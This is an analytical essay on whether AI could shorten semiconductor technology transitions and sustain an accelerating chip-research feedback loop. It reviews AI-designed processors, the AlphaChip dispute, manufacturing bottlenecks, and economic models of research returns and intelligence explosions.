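|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the chip's main parts and how they exchange data | Simulations of real programs |
| Logic design and verification | Describing the circuits and searching for errors | Simulations and human review |
| Physical layout | Placing circuits and wires on the silicon | Running time of the design software |
| Device and materials research | Finding transistor structures and materials that work | Making and measuring samples |
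| Process integration | Combining about a thousand manufacturing steps so that most chips work | Passage of test wafers through the factory |
| Tool building | Developing the machines that print, coat and etch wafers | Precision parts and prototype tests |
| Factory construction and ramp | Building and equipping a plant, then raising its output | Construction, deliveries and trial production |

Most of what AI has achieved so far is in the first three stages.

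### Processors designed by AI agents

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a special programming language, and software converts the description into circuits. Engineers test the design in simulation before the chip is made, because nobody can patch a mistake in a finished chip. This testing, called verification, often takes more than half of a project's budget.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how AI agents from their start-up, Verkor, designed a small processor called VerCore. It uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor carries out. The agents drafted and reviewed a design, then wrote the circuits and a test for each module. They ran test programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of an existing RISC-V simulator. When the results differed, the agents traced and fixed the error. Finally, they produced a layout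 and revised the design until its clock could run at 1.48 gigahertz, below the target of 1.6.

Verkor did not have a chip made. Its agents used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so a factory could not manufacture the layout as it stands. The company puts VerCore's performance near that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. These figures come from the vendor, but Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, reports a similar result from one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. An older AI-generated RISC-V processor was manufactured, and according to TechPowerUp it ran at 300 megahertz in an outdated 65-nanometre process.

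Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip takes. This comparison overstates the speed-up, because VerCore is far simpler than a commercial chip. Krishna and his co-authors expect experienced architects with such agents to finish the most complex designs in three to six months, which would be a sixfold speed-up. They also saw the agents make elementary mistakes. One agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if the chip executed the code line by line.

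Two months later, Verkor reported a much larger design in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). In 80 hours, its agents designed an accelerator for a method Google had announced for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while generating text. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units, and the agents laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor again did not report making a custom chip. It had too few simulation servers to test the design with a full language model on more than very short texts, and it names human review as the main bottleneck.

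Architect Labs, another start-up, announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote the specification. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, and the company projects that a real chip would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer for robots. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The company says it can rebuild and retest the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs of the whole chip, where the design software takes longer (凤凰网, *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款*, 2026).

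Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports a start-up's bolder claim that its AI agents designed a new kind of processor. The start-up says the processor has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional one, or 3.83 times on programs that AI had not tuned for it. These results also come from tests without a finished chip.

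People still direct much of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the processor, while a human set the goals for each stage, approved the work and decided when to stop.

### Improving a mature processor

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, gave agents a harder task and measured the result more thoroughly. The agents had to improve BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. In each round, they studied detailed records of how the processor ran, proposed changes, wrote them into the design and tested it on 128 excerpts from a standard set of programs. The agents could not see or change the test environment, which kept them from cheating.

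In less than a month, the agents produced a design that ran the full programs 2.34 times as fast as the original. It completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle and had a 27% faster clock.

At first, Cui's team told the agents to improve only the number of instructions per cycle. The agents raised it by 74% but made the slowest chain of circuits 2.5 times as long. With its clock slowed to match, the processor would have run programs at about 70% of their original speed (1.74 / 2.5). The agents recovered the loss after the team gave them timing data and asked them to optimise total running time.

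The timing data came from an old 130-nanometre process whose details are public. When Cui and her colleagues checked the final design in a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest chain was about 14% longer than the original's, so the new design would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the original there (1.85 / 1.14). The agents could not correct this because confidentiality agreements kept the commercial process data from them, a problem that a chip manufacturer with its own AI system would not have.

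One round took 41 hours, mostly to simulate the design and convert it into circuits. Even infinitely fast agents would have shortened a round only modestly. Better simulators and more servers would help more, so physics does not set the minimum time for design work. The humans also spent many months developing the procedure and had to help with a few complicated bugs.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

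After designing a chip's logic, engineers decide where each part goes on the silicon. They try to keep wires short, which reduces delay and power use, without crowding too many into one place. Large memory blocks are especially hard to place because moving one affects the wires to many other parts.

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to lay out chips by trial and error. The system places memory blocks one at a time on a grid, and conventional software then fills in the small circuits. A formula scores the finished layout on estimated wire length and crowding, and a neural network uses the scores to improve later placements. The network trains on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one. The team reported layouts at least comparable to those of human experts in under six hours,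 for a task that can take engineers months.

Google says it has used AlphaChip in three successive generations of its AI chip, the TPU. It reported that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, with wires on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers.

Andrew Kahng, who had helped prepare the industry roadmap's clock forecasts, wrote a favourable commentary on the 2021 paper but later withdrew his commentary. In 2023, he and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the paper's method and found that older techniques usually did as well or better. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it. Commercial layout software also did well.

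Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not trained the system on earlier chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum with further details of the method.

The objection about training is strong because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. But outsiders cannot repeat Google's original comparison, since its TPU layouts are confidential. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it is useful, but does not show that it beats the best commercial software. The dispute matters little for the length of a transition, because even if AlphaChip does everything Google claims, it saves a few months per chip and does not change the manufacturing process.

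The AlphaChip team later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which wants AI to design the chips that AI runs on. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of such companies, reports that Ricursive is valued at $4 billion. According to the survey, AI is cutting the usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, but start-ups are at a disadvantage because established companies hold most real chip designs and may see a start-up that sells chips as a competitor. The established suppliers of design software are also building agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make a set of seven agents generally available by the end of 2026.

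### From a finished design to volume production

OpenAI (2026) says that it and its partner Broadcom took its first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Tape-out is when a design goes to the factory, so the nine months don't include manufacturing. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* because they start with the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. OpenAI told them that AI had reduced the area of two kinds of computing block by 8% and 10%. Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI.

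Tape-out was in November 2025. By August 2026, engineers had been working with real chips for three months, and a revised version was in the factory. Shan and his co-authors expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027.

| Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| First hiring to tape-out | 16 months |
| Tape-out to first chips in the laboratory | 6 months |
| First chips to most of the output | 19 months |

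If AI had made the first period ten times faster, the total would have fallen from 41 months to about 27. AI could also speed up the software work, the testing and the revision, which took some of the later months. But Jalapeño uses an existing TSMC manufacturing process, so its schedule doesn't include the search for a new transistor or material.

Shibo Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, thinks development cycles could fall to a third of their current length. Chen, an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, gives no data but says that design problems that used to take weeks now often take days. He expects that faster design will soon make manufacturing capacity the visible constraint.

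### Materials, manufacturing steps and machines

AI has produced long lists of candidate materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. That year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the lab's measurements and concluded that it had not discovered any new material.

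Even an accurate list of stable crystals would have helped Intel only a little in its search for a gate insulator, because hafnium oxide was among the company's candidates from early on. Software that predicts whether a crystal is stable does not show how to grow a flawless layer of it or which metals will work on top of it.

Process engineers have a similar problem when they tune a manufacturing step. To etch a hole, for example, they adjust the pressure, temperature, power and gas flows, which all affect one another. In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching machines, tested human engineers and algorithms on a simulated version of this task in which each trial had a price. The engineers made faster progress at the start, while the algorithms were more efficient close to the target. When an expert started and an algorithm finished, reaching the target cost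 about half as much as it did for the best expert alone.

That result is encouraging, but it concerns one step, and process integration has to combine about a thousand. If each of 1,000 steps leaves a chip intact 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips survive them all (0.999^1000). At 99.99%, 90% survive. With a new material, one step can also damage what an earlier step made, as when the heat in Intel's standard process threatened its metal gates. Engineers often discover such problems only after the wafer has gone through many more steps.

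Computers have brought a clearer gain in lithography. A chip's smallest features are finer than the light can reproduce sharply, so engineers calculate a distorted mask pattern that prints as the intended shape. In 2023, Nvidia claimed that its software for this calculation, cuLitho, ran 40 times faster on graphics chips than the usual method did on ordinary processors. A mask that had taken two weeks to compute would be computed overnight. The company later said that generative AI doubled that speed, so most of the gain came from different hardware, not AI. Factories still have to make the mask and print test wafers with it.

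Building new manufacturing machines is the stage with the least public evidence of help from AI. In 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to use its models in research and in ASML's machines. The investment shows that ASML expects AI to help, but not that it has helped yet. AI could plausibly help with the kinds of problems that delayed extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example by simulating the plasma in the light source. Engineers would still have to build the next prototype and run it long enough to see what wears out.

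### Factories and the memory shortage of 2026

A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. Existing factories can adopt a new technology sooner, but they need new machines and time to raise the share of chips that work.

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 shows that production can lag behind demand even when the technology is ready. AI systems use a lot of memory, partly because a loaded model has to stay in it between requests, as bayesiansapien's *Semiconductor Week 17, 2026* (2026) explains. AI chips also need stacked memory, which takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory.

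According to bayesiansapien, this demand was driving up memory prices by April 2026, and analysts had raised their forecasts for the chip industry. In May, Krishna and colleagues wrote that memory was in short supply, and presented their accelerator partly as a way to use less of it.

Memory makers knew how to make these chips, and customers were paying higher prices for them. But the makers could not expand output fast enough, because new capacity requires clean rooms and machines. Caution may also have slowed expansion, since memory prices have repeatedly collapsed after companies built too many factories. Better forecasts could have persuaded memory makers to start building earlier, but a smarter researcher who joined them in 2026 could have added little output that year.

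The shortage mainly affects the chip production loop, which makes more chips of a known kind, but it also affects new technology, because a better AI chip is of little use without memory. AI could avoid part of the problem by improving chip designs that existing factories can make. Forethought expects developers to try this before anything that requires refitting a factory.

### What faster thinking can save

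Suppose a transition takes 15 years, made up of 6 years of thinking and 9 years of physical work. This split is an illustration, since nobody has measured the shares. If AI does the thinking s times faster and the physical work stays the same, the transition takes

T = 6/s + 9 years

| Speed of thinking | Length of the transition |
|---|---|
| 1× | 15 years |
| 2× | 12 years |
| 10× | 9.6 years |
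| 100× | 9.06 years |
| Unlimited | 9 years |

By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole. Here, thinking 100 times faster makes the transition only 1.7 times faster, and any further increase in thinking speed would save at most about three more weeks.

The calculation assumes that faster researchers would run the same experiments as slower ones, which is unlikely. They could simulate more experiments in advance, skip those unlikely to succeed, and run more at the same time.

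However, the speedup from running trials in parallel grows more slowly than the number of trials. Suppose engineers know that the right value for a setting lies in one of 64 narrow ranges, and each trial shows whether that value is higher or lower than the one tested. With one trial per round, they halve the possibilities each time and need six rounds. With three trials per round, they cut the possibilities to a quarter each time and need three rounds, or nine trials in total. To finish in one round, they need 63 trials.

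A second illustration divides the 9 physical years into 24 three-month rounds of experiments and 3 years of equipment and factory work. Suppose better simulation and better choices remove half of the rounds, parallel trials halve the remainder, and fewer corrections and faster deliveries save a year of equipment and factory work.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 6 years | 0.06 years |
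| Rounds of experiments | 6 years (24 rounds) | 1.5 years (6 rounds) |
| Equipment and factory work | 3 years | 2 years |
| Total | 15 years | about 3.6 years |

The transition is now about four times faster. Most of the further reduction from the first calculation's 9 years comes from needing fewer rounds. If each round also took one month instead of three, the total would be about 2.6 years. Engineers already shorten rounds by running only the steps they want to study, as Intel did when it tested insulators in simple capacitors instead of whole transistors.

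Getting below one year would be much harder. Even if a single three-month round were enough, the equipment and factory work would have to shrink from three years to about eight months. That might be possible for a new material that existing machines can deposit, but it is hard to imagine for a machine like ASML's unless AI also controlled much faster ways of making its parts.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

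The second calculation depends on how many experiments a very capable researcher could do without. Yudkowsky took an extreme position in 2008, writing that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He argued that human scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data. If that is also true of chip research, AI could replace many experiments with better analysis of a few.

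Intel's work on the new gate partly supports this view. A better researcher might have recognised from the first few measurements that gaps in the insulating layers were causing the poor results, and avoided much of the two-year delay. Intel's simulations also correctly predicted that a metal gate would help.

The agents that improved the BOOM processor did something similar on a small scale. One redesigned the circuit that predicts which instructions come next, and its own model indicated that the predictions would improve, but they got worse in the full simulation. A later agent analysed the records of that failure, ruled out several explanations and found that the circuit was overwriting useful entries too early. The corrected design made about 8% fewer wrong predictions. The failed test gave the later agent enough information to find the problem, but the first agent had not foreseen it,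 even though the agents could inspect every circuit in the system.

In a factory, researchers know much less about the system. A low yield may come from a worn part, an impurity in one delivery of chemicals or a slight difference between two machines. Researchers can't derive these facts from a general theory, so they have to measure them. A more intelligent AI can reduce the number of measurements by picking the most informative ones, and more sensors can collect more data from each wafer, but neither can reveal a fault that has not yet occurred.

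Some tests also have a minimum length because they measure ageing. Chip makers commonly run samples for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at high temperature and voltage to imitate years of use. A better theory of ageing could justify a shorter test, but companies would need long-term data before they trusted the theory for chips they sell by the million.

The case that AI could reduce the number of experiments is therefore strongest in device and materials research, where people lose years to wrong explanations, and weaker in process integration and the ramp. If AI had cut Intel's seven-year search for a working gate to one year and changed nothing else, the transition would have taken about five years instead of eleven. A similar speedup would have mattered less for extreme ultraviolet lithography. If researchers had shown that the method worked and found companies to pay for it in one year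 instead of twelve, they would still have needed 22 years to build a prototype and make it reliable, unless AI had also reduced the number of machines they had to build and test.

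## Whether returns to chip research are high enough for acceleration

Even if AI cuts one chip technology transition from fifteen years to four, the next may be harder. The chip technology loop accelerates only if better chips add research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists have estimated how quickly chip research got harder under Moore's law, and their figures favour acceleration by a wide margin. That margin shrinks or disappears for some other measures of chip performance.

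### When a loop accelerates

The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is cumulative because new chips build on all earlier work. 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much effort as 100 people do in the same time.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a Forethought research note, uses a small example to explain why the threshold is 1. A system has received 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, the system must reinvest 4 units to keep them growing at 1%, which requires an output of 40. Growth therefore speeds up if output has more than doubled by then, and slows down if it has less than doubled.

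Economists often describe the same thing with a second number, β, which measures diminishing returns:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Whenever A doubles, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. To find r, write the growth rate as (dA/dt)/A and move every A to one side:

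A^(β−1) dA = αS dt

Integrating both sides shows that A^β is proportional to cumulative effort, ignoring a starting constant. A is therefore proportional to (cumulative effort)^(1/β), and r = 1/β.

If AI does all the research and runs on the chips it improves, so that S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A when β is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the doubling times if the first doubling takes two years.

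| β | r | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.13 years | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 years | 0.66 years | 0.22 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 years | 8 years | 32 years | no limit |

In Yudkowsky's model of researchers who run on their own chips, chips never get harder to improve, so β is 0. The square-root example that supports Hanson has a β of 2. Their dispute therefore depends partly on the value of β, which economists can estimate.

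### Eighteen times the research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many researchers 30 chip companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment could have hired with their total research spending. It divides that spending by the average income of college-educated men. The estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. One doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure.

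The increase is 8-fold if we count only spending closely tied to semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

Bloom and colleagues found that returns diminished much less in chips than in almost anything else they studied, despite the 18-fold increase. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year, while research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. These growth rates, and the others used with β below, are compounded continuously.

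| Field | β |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 |
| US companies, by several measures of growth | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 |

Only one measure of cotton yields was lower, at −0.9, which means that yield improvements became easier to find. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies hired so many more researchers and made so much progress.

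With a β of 0.2, r is 5, so doubling cumulative research multiplies the transistor count by 32. The same division with the 8-fold and 26-fold increases gives r values of about 7.3 and 4.6. r is therefore far above 1 under each measure of spending.

There are better reasons to think that an r of 5 is too high for an automated loop. Twice as many researchers may make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues expect this duplication to matter more if research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually. Chip research took about ten years to double, while an accelerating loop would soon double it much faster.

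Chip makers have also used ideas from other fields, such as materials science. These ideas made chip research look more productive than it was, which strengthens the finding that its productivity fell. But AI that automated only chip research would not speed up the supply of outside ideas, so its returns would be lower than the historical figure suggests.

### How much research AI would have to automate

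The loop does not need full automation to accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. The technological feedback comes from better chips and software doing more of the research that improves chips and software, and the economic feedback comes from higher output paying for more research.

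With only software and hardware research, and without the economic feedback, the condition can be simplified to

f_H/β_H + f_S/β_S > 1

Here f_H and f_S are the shares of hardware and software research tasks that AI does, and β_H and β_S measure how sharply returns diminish in each field. Every term is an automated share multiplied by r.

If β_H is 0.2, automating 20% of hardware research reaches the threshold. At that β, each doubling of chip performance makes the next one take 15% more research (2^0.2 = 1.15). If AI does a fifth of the tasks and its capacity doubles along with the chips, total research effort also rises by 15%, which offsets the added difficulty. If AI does a larger share, effort rises faster than difficulty. The calculation assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for a fixed amount of human work on the rest.

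The threshold falls to 17% if AI automates the same share of software and hardware research, because advances in both improve the AI that does the work, and to 13% if AI automates that share in all sectors. The 17% figure implies a β of about 1 for software.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. A singularity in such models is a date when performance becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Under the simplified condition, fully automating software research contributes 1/1, which is exactly the threshold, and automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Much of the margin in the simulation may therefore come from the low β for chips.

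Barely crossing the threshold would not produce a fast takeoff. If AI does 25% of hardware research, the number of human researchers stays constant and the first doubling takes two years, each later doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. The eleventh doubling still takes 1.4 years, and the model reaches its singularity after 59 years, compared with 4.7 years under full automation.

The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn its result if task automation advances fast enough. This answers the worry that AI will be unable to do certain tasks for a while, but it is a weaker answer for work that takes a fixed time whoever does it, such as a 1,000-hour ageing test.

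### The time one round takes

The simplified condition omits the delay between designing a better chip and running AI on it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, the generation time is seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better way to train models, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography.

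Ord proves that a loop with separate rounds can reach a singularity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and might then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed before it levels off.

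A small calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose r is 5, AI does all the chip research, and the first doubling takes three years. In the continuous version, the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately. In the delayed version, they move to better chips only at the end of each three-year round.

| Years | Performance, no delay | Performance, three-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
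| 3 | 2× | 2× |
| 6 | 11× | 6× |
| 9 | infinite since year 7 | 77× |
| 12 | infinite | about 500,000× |

Real chips would hit physical limits long before reaching the last figure, so the first rows are more informative. With a delay of three years, six years of fully automated research improve chips only sixfold. If each round took 15 years and brought the same gains, the sixfold improvement would take 30 years. High returns are therefore compatible with a slow takeoff.

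The process could still be harmful even if its rounds are slow. Ord notes that AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would bring a decade of progress every year without any acceleration.

### Forethought's estimate for chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate r for computing per dollar, which reflects both cheaper chips and chips that use less energy. They start with historical data and adjust it.

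| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Recent returns to all inputs into hardware research | about 5 |
| Returns to thinking alone, taken to be 60% of those inputs | about 3 |
| Better chips also allow larger and more capable AI models | about 6 |
| The easiest improvements are already gone | about 4 |
| Experts think current chip technology is near its limits | lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

They judge it about 65% likely that the chip technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They put the chance at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops combined, because the r values of loops running together add up. The 65% is cautious, since the loop would still accelerate even if the estimate of 4 were almost four times too high. But they describe their work as a rough research note, and the last two adjustments rest on judgement.

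The reduction of r from 5 to 3 matters most for the role of experiments. Multiplying r by 0.6 implies that a hundredfold increase in thinking, with no increase in equipment or materials, multiplies research output by 100^0.6, or about 16. In the earlier illustration of a 15-year transition with 9 years of physical work, thinking 100 times faster made the whole transition only 1.7 times faster. The results differ because extra thinking can replace some of the physical work in Forethought's calculation, while the illustration keeps every experiment. The figure of 16 is the better guide if AI can learn much more from each experiment. Otherwise, the loop may stall even though r was high in the past.

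The increase in r from 3 to 6 depends on AI models doing better research when they are trained with more computing. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as many copies of a model. AI developers can also use them to train a larger model that produces more research per unit of computing. Davidson estimates that doubling the computing used in training multiplies research per unit of computing by two to four, and the note uses two. If larger models stopped being better researchers, r would be about 3 before the downward adjustments.

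### What the end of Dennard scaling does to the estimate

Bloom and his co-authors measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip. They mention computing per watt and the cost of computing as alternatives. The choice has mattered much more since these measures diverged around 2005.

A higher β raises the share of research that AI has to automate. The first row of the table below matches the thresholds of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The other rows apply the simplified condition to higher values of β, while keeping software's β at 1.

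| β for hardware | r | Threshold, hardware research alone | Threshold, software and hardware together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The arithmetic of Dennard scaling gives a rough estimate of how much β changed. Each doubling of transistors raised the work done at the same power 2.8-fold (one and a half doublings) under Dennard scaling, but raises it only 1.4-fold (half a doubling) at a fixed voltage. If r is 5 for the number of transistors, then r for work at fixed power was 7.5 under Dennard scaling and is 2.5 without it. On this estimate, the end of Dennard scaling cut returns by two thirds and raised the threshold for hardware research alone from 13% to 40%, but the loop would still accelerate under full automation.

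Another way to estimate β is to divide the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of each measure, as Bloom's formula implies for steady growth. The next table shows the results for the trends described earlier if effort grew by 6.8% a year, as it did between 1971 and 2014. Spending on AI chips has risen sharply since then, so the last column shows β if effort had grown by 20% a year instead.

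| Measure | Yearly growth | β with effort growing 6.8% | β with effort growing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency before 2004 | 46% | 0.15 | – |
| Clock frequency, 2004–2014 | 0.5% | 13 | – |
| Switching operations per unit of energy, earlier trend | 53% | 0.13 | – |
| Switching operations per unit of energy, later trend | 22% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Computing per dollar of AI chips, 2023–2025 | 40% | 0.17 | 0.5 |

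These figures are rough, and the figure for computing per dollar comes from three years in which most of the gain followed a single change of chip generation. But for clock frequency, β clearly rose from far below the threshold to far above it within a few years, in the same industry and with the same researchers. Even if clock frequency had doubled every decade, as the National Research Council forecast, β would have been about 1.

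Returns are still high enough for acceleration when measured by energy per operation or computing per dollar, but the energy figure is only just below the threshold of 1 if research effort has grown by 20% a year. The size of the remaining margin is uncertain because there is no good estimate of research effort since 2014.

Which β matters depends on what limits the AI researchers. If a company has a fixed chip budget, computing per dollar determines how many AI researchers it can run. If it cannot get more electricity, energy per operation determines that number. Serial speed limits how fast each researcher can think. Since 2005, chip research has yielded high returns in the number of AI researchers a company could run and very low returns in their individual speed. A loop with these returns produces more and more researchers, while those in Yudkowsky's model think faster and faster. A larger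 group can run many simulations at once, but it duplicates more work and helps less with problems that must be solved in sequence.

Chess programs improve steadily in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Ord shows that such a change of scale cannot create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Transistor count and clock frequency are different physical quantities, so switching from one to the other is more than a change of scale.

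Estimated returns to software research also depend on the measure used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates returns of 3.45 when measured by the share of research tasks AI can do and 1.07 when measured by research output per unit of computing. Both uncertainty ranges extend below 1.

Someone who calculated a β of 0.15 in 2003, from decades of good data, could not have predicted from it that clock frequency was about to stall. Ord argues more generally that returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns outside that range may be very different.

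### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. His evidence includes the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in the research problems that remain, not in who works on them. Even mildly diminishing returns add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

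Thorstad is right that chips became harder to improve. The best reply is that his own evidence suggests they improved much faster than the difficulty rose. An 18-fold rise in research capacity was enough to keep Moore's law going. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the researchers had run on those chips, and their number had grown in proportion, research capacity would also have risen about three-million-fold.

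Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the economists' study, questions whether "harder" is the right word. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so each later doubling added far more transistors. Researchers needed more people for each doubling than before, but far fewer for each transistor added.

This distinction also affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates the rate of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. He assumes that roughly constant effort produced Moore's law, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to performance. Thorstad correctly objects that effort had grown enormously, and concludes that recalcitrance rose. But the 18-fold increase is in the effort per doubling,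 and a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds a thousand times as many units as one from 1 to 2. With a β of 0.2, the effort per unit falls in inverse proportion to performance to the power of 0.8. That is only slightly slower than Bostrom assumed, and still fast enough for an explosion in his model.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In weather forecasting and games such as chess, exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains. This is a good objection to equating better chips with smarter AI. It has less force once AI can do chip research, because a company can use better chips to run more copies of the same AI, which increases research capacity even if no copy becomes more intelligent.

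Thorstad's doubts about how long acceleration can last are harder to answer. Both sides cite world population as an example. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion, because more people also found more ways to produce food. Thorstad cites a 1960 paper that extended this trend to an infinite population in November 2026. Growth slowed long before then, and he cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

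Forethought agrees that accelerating growth always ends, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. They disagree mainly about how far technology can improve before returns fall below the threshold for acceleration. For chips, the answer depends on how much room for improvement remained after Dennard scaling ended.

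## Where computing gains came from after the breakdown and how much room is left

Between 2012 and 2024, Nvidia raised the peak speed of its AI chips about 5,000-fold, and little of that gain came from faster clocks. Its H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, while a Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz in 2003. Most of the 5,000-fold gain came from changes that engineers can make only once or a few times.

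### Nvidia's breakdown of a 5,000-fold gain

The first large gain after 2005 came from parallel chips. A graphics chip (GPU) contains many simple arithmetic units. Neural networks run well on it because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the chip can do many of these multiplications at once.

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally lists the gains that came on top of this. He compares the K20X of 2012, which performs about 4 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs up to 20,000 trillion.

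| Source of the gain | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (4 bits instead of 32) | 32 | 32 |
| More arithmetic per instruction | 12.5 | 400 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 1,200 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 2,400 |
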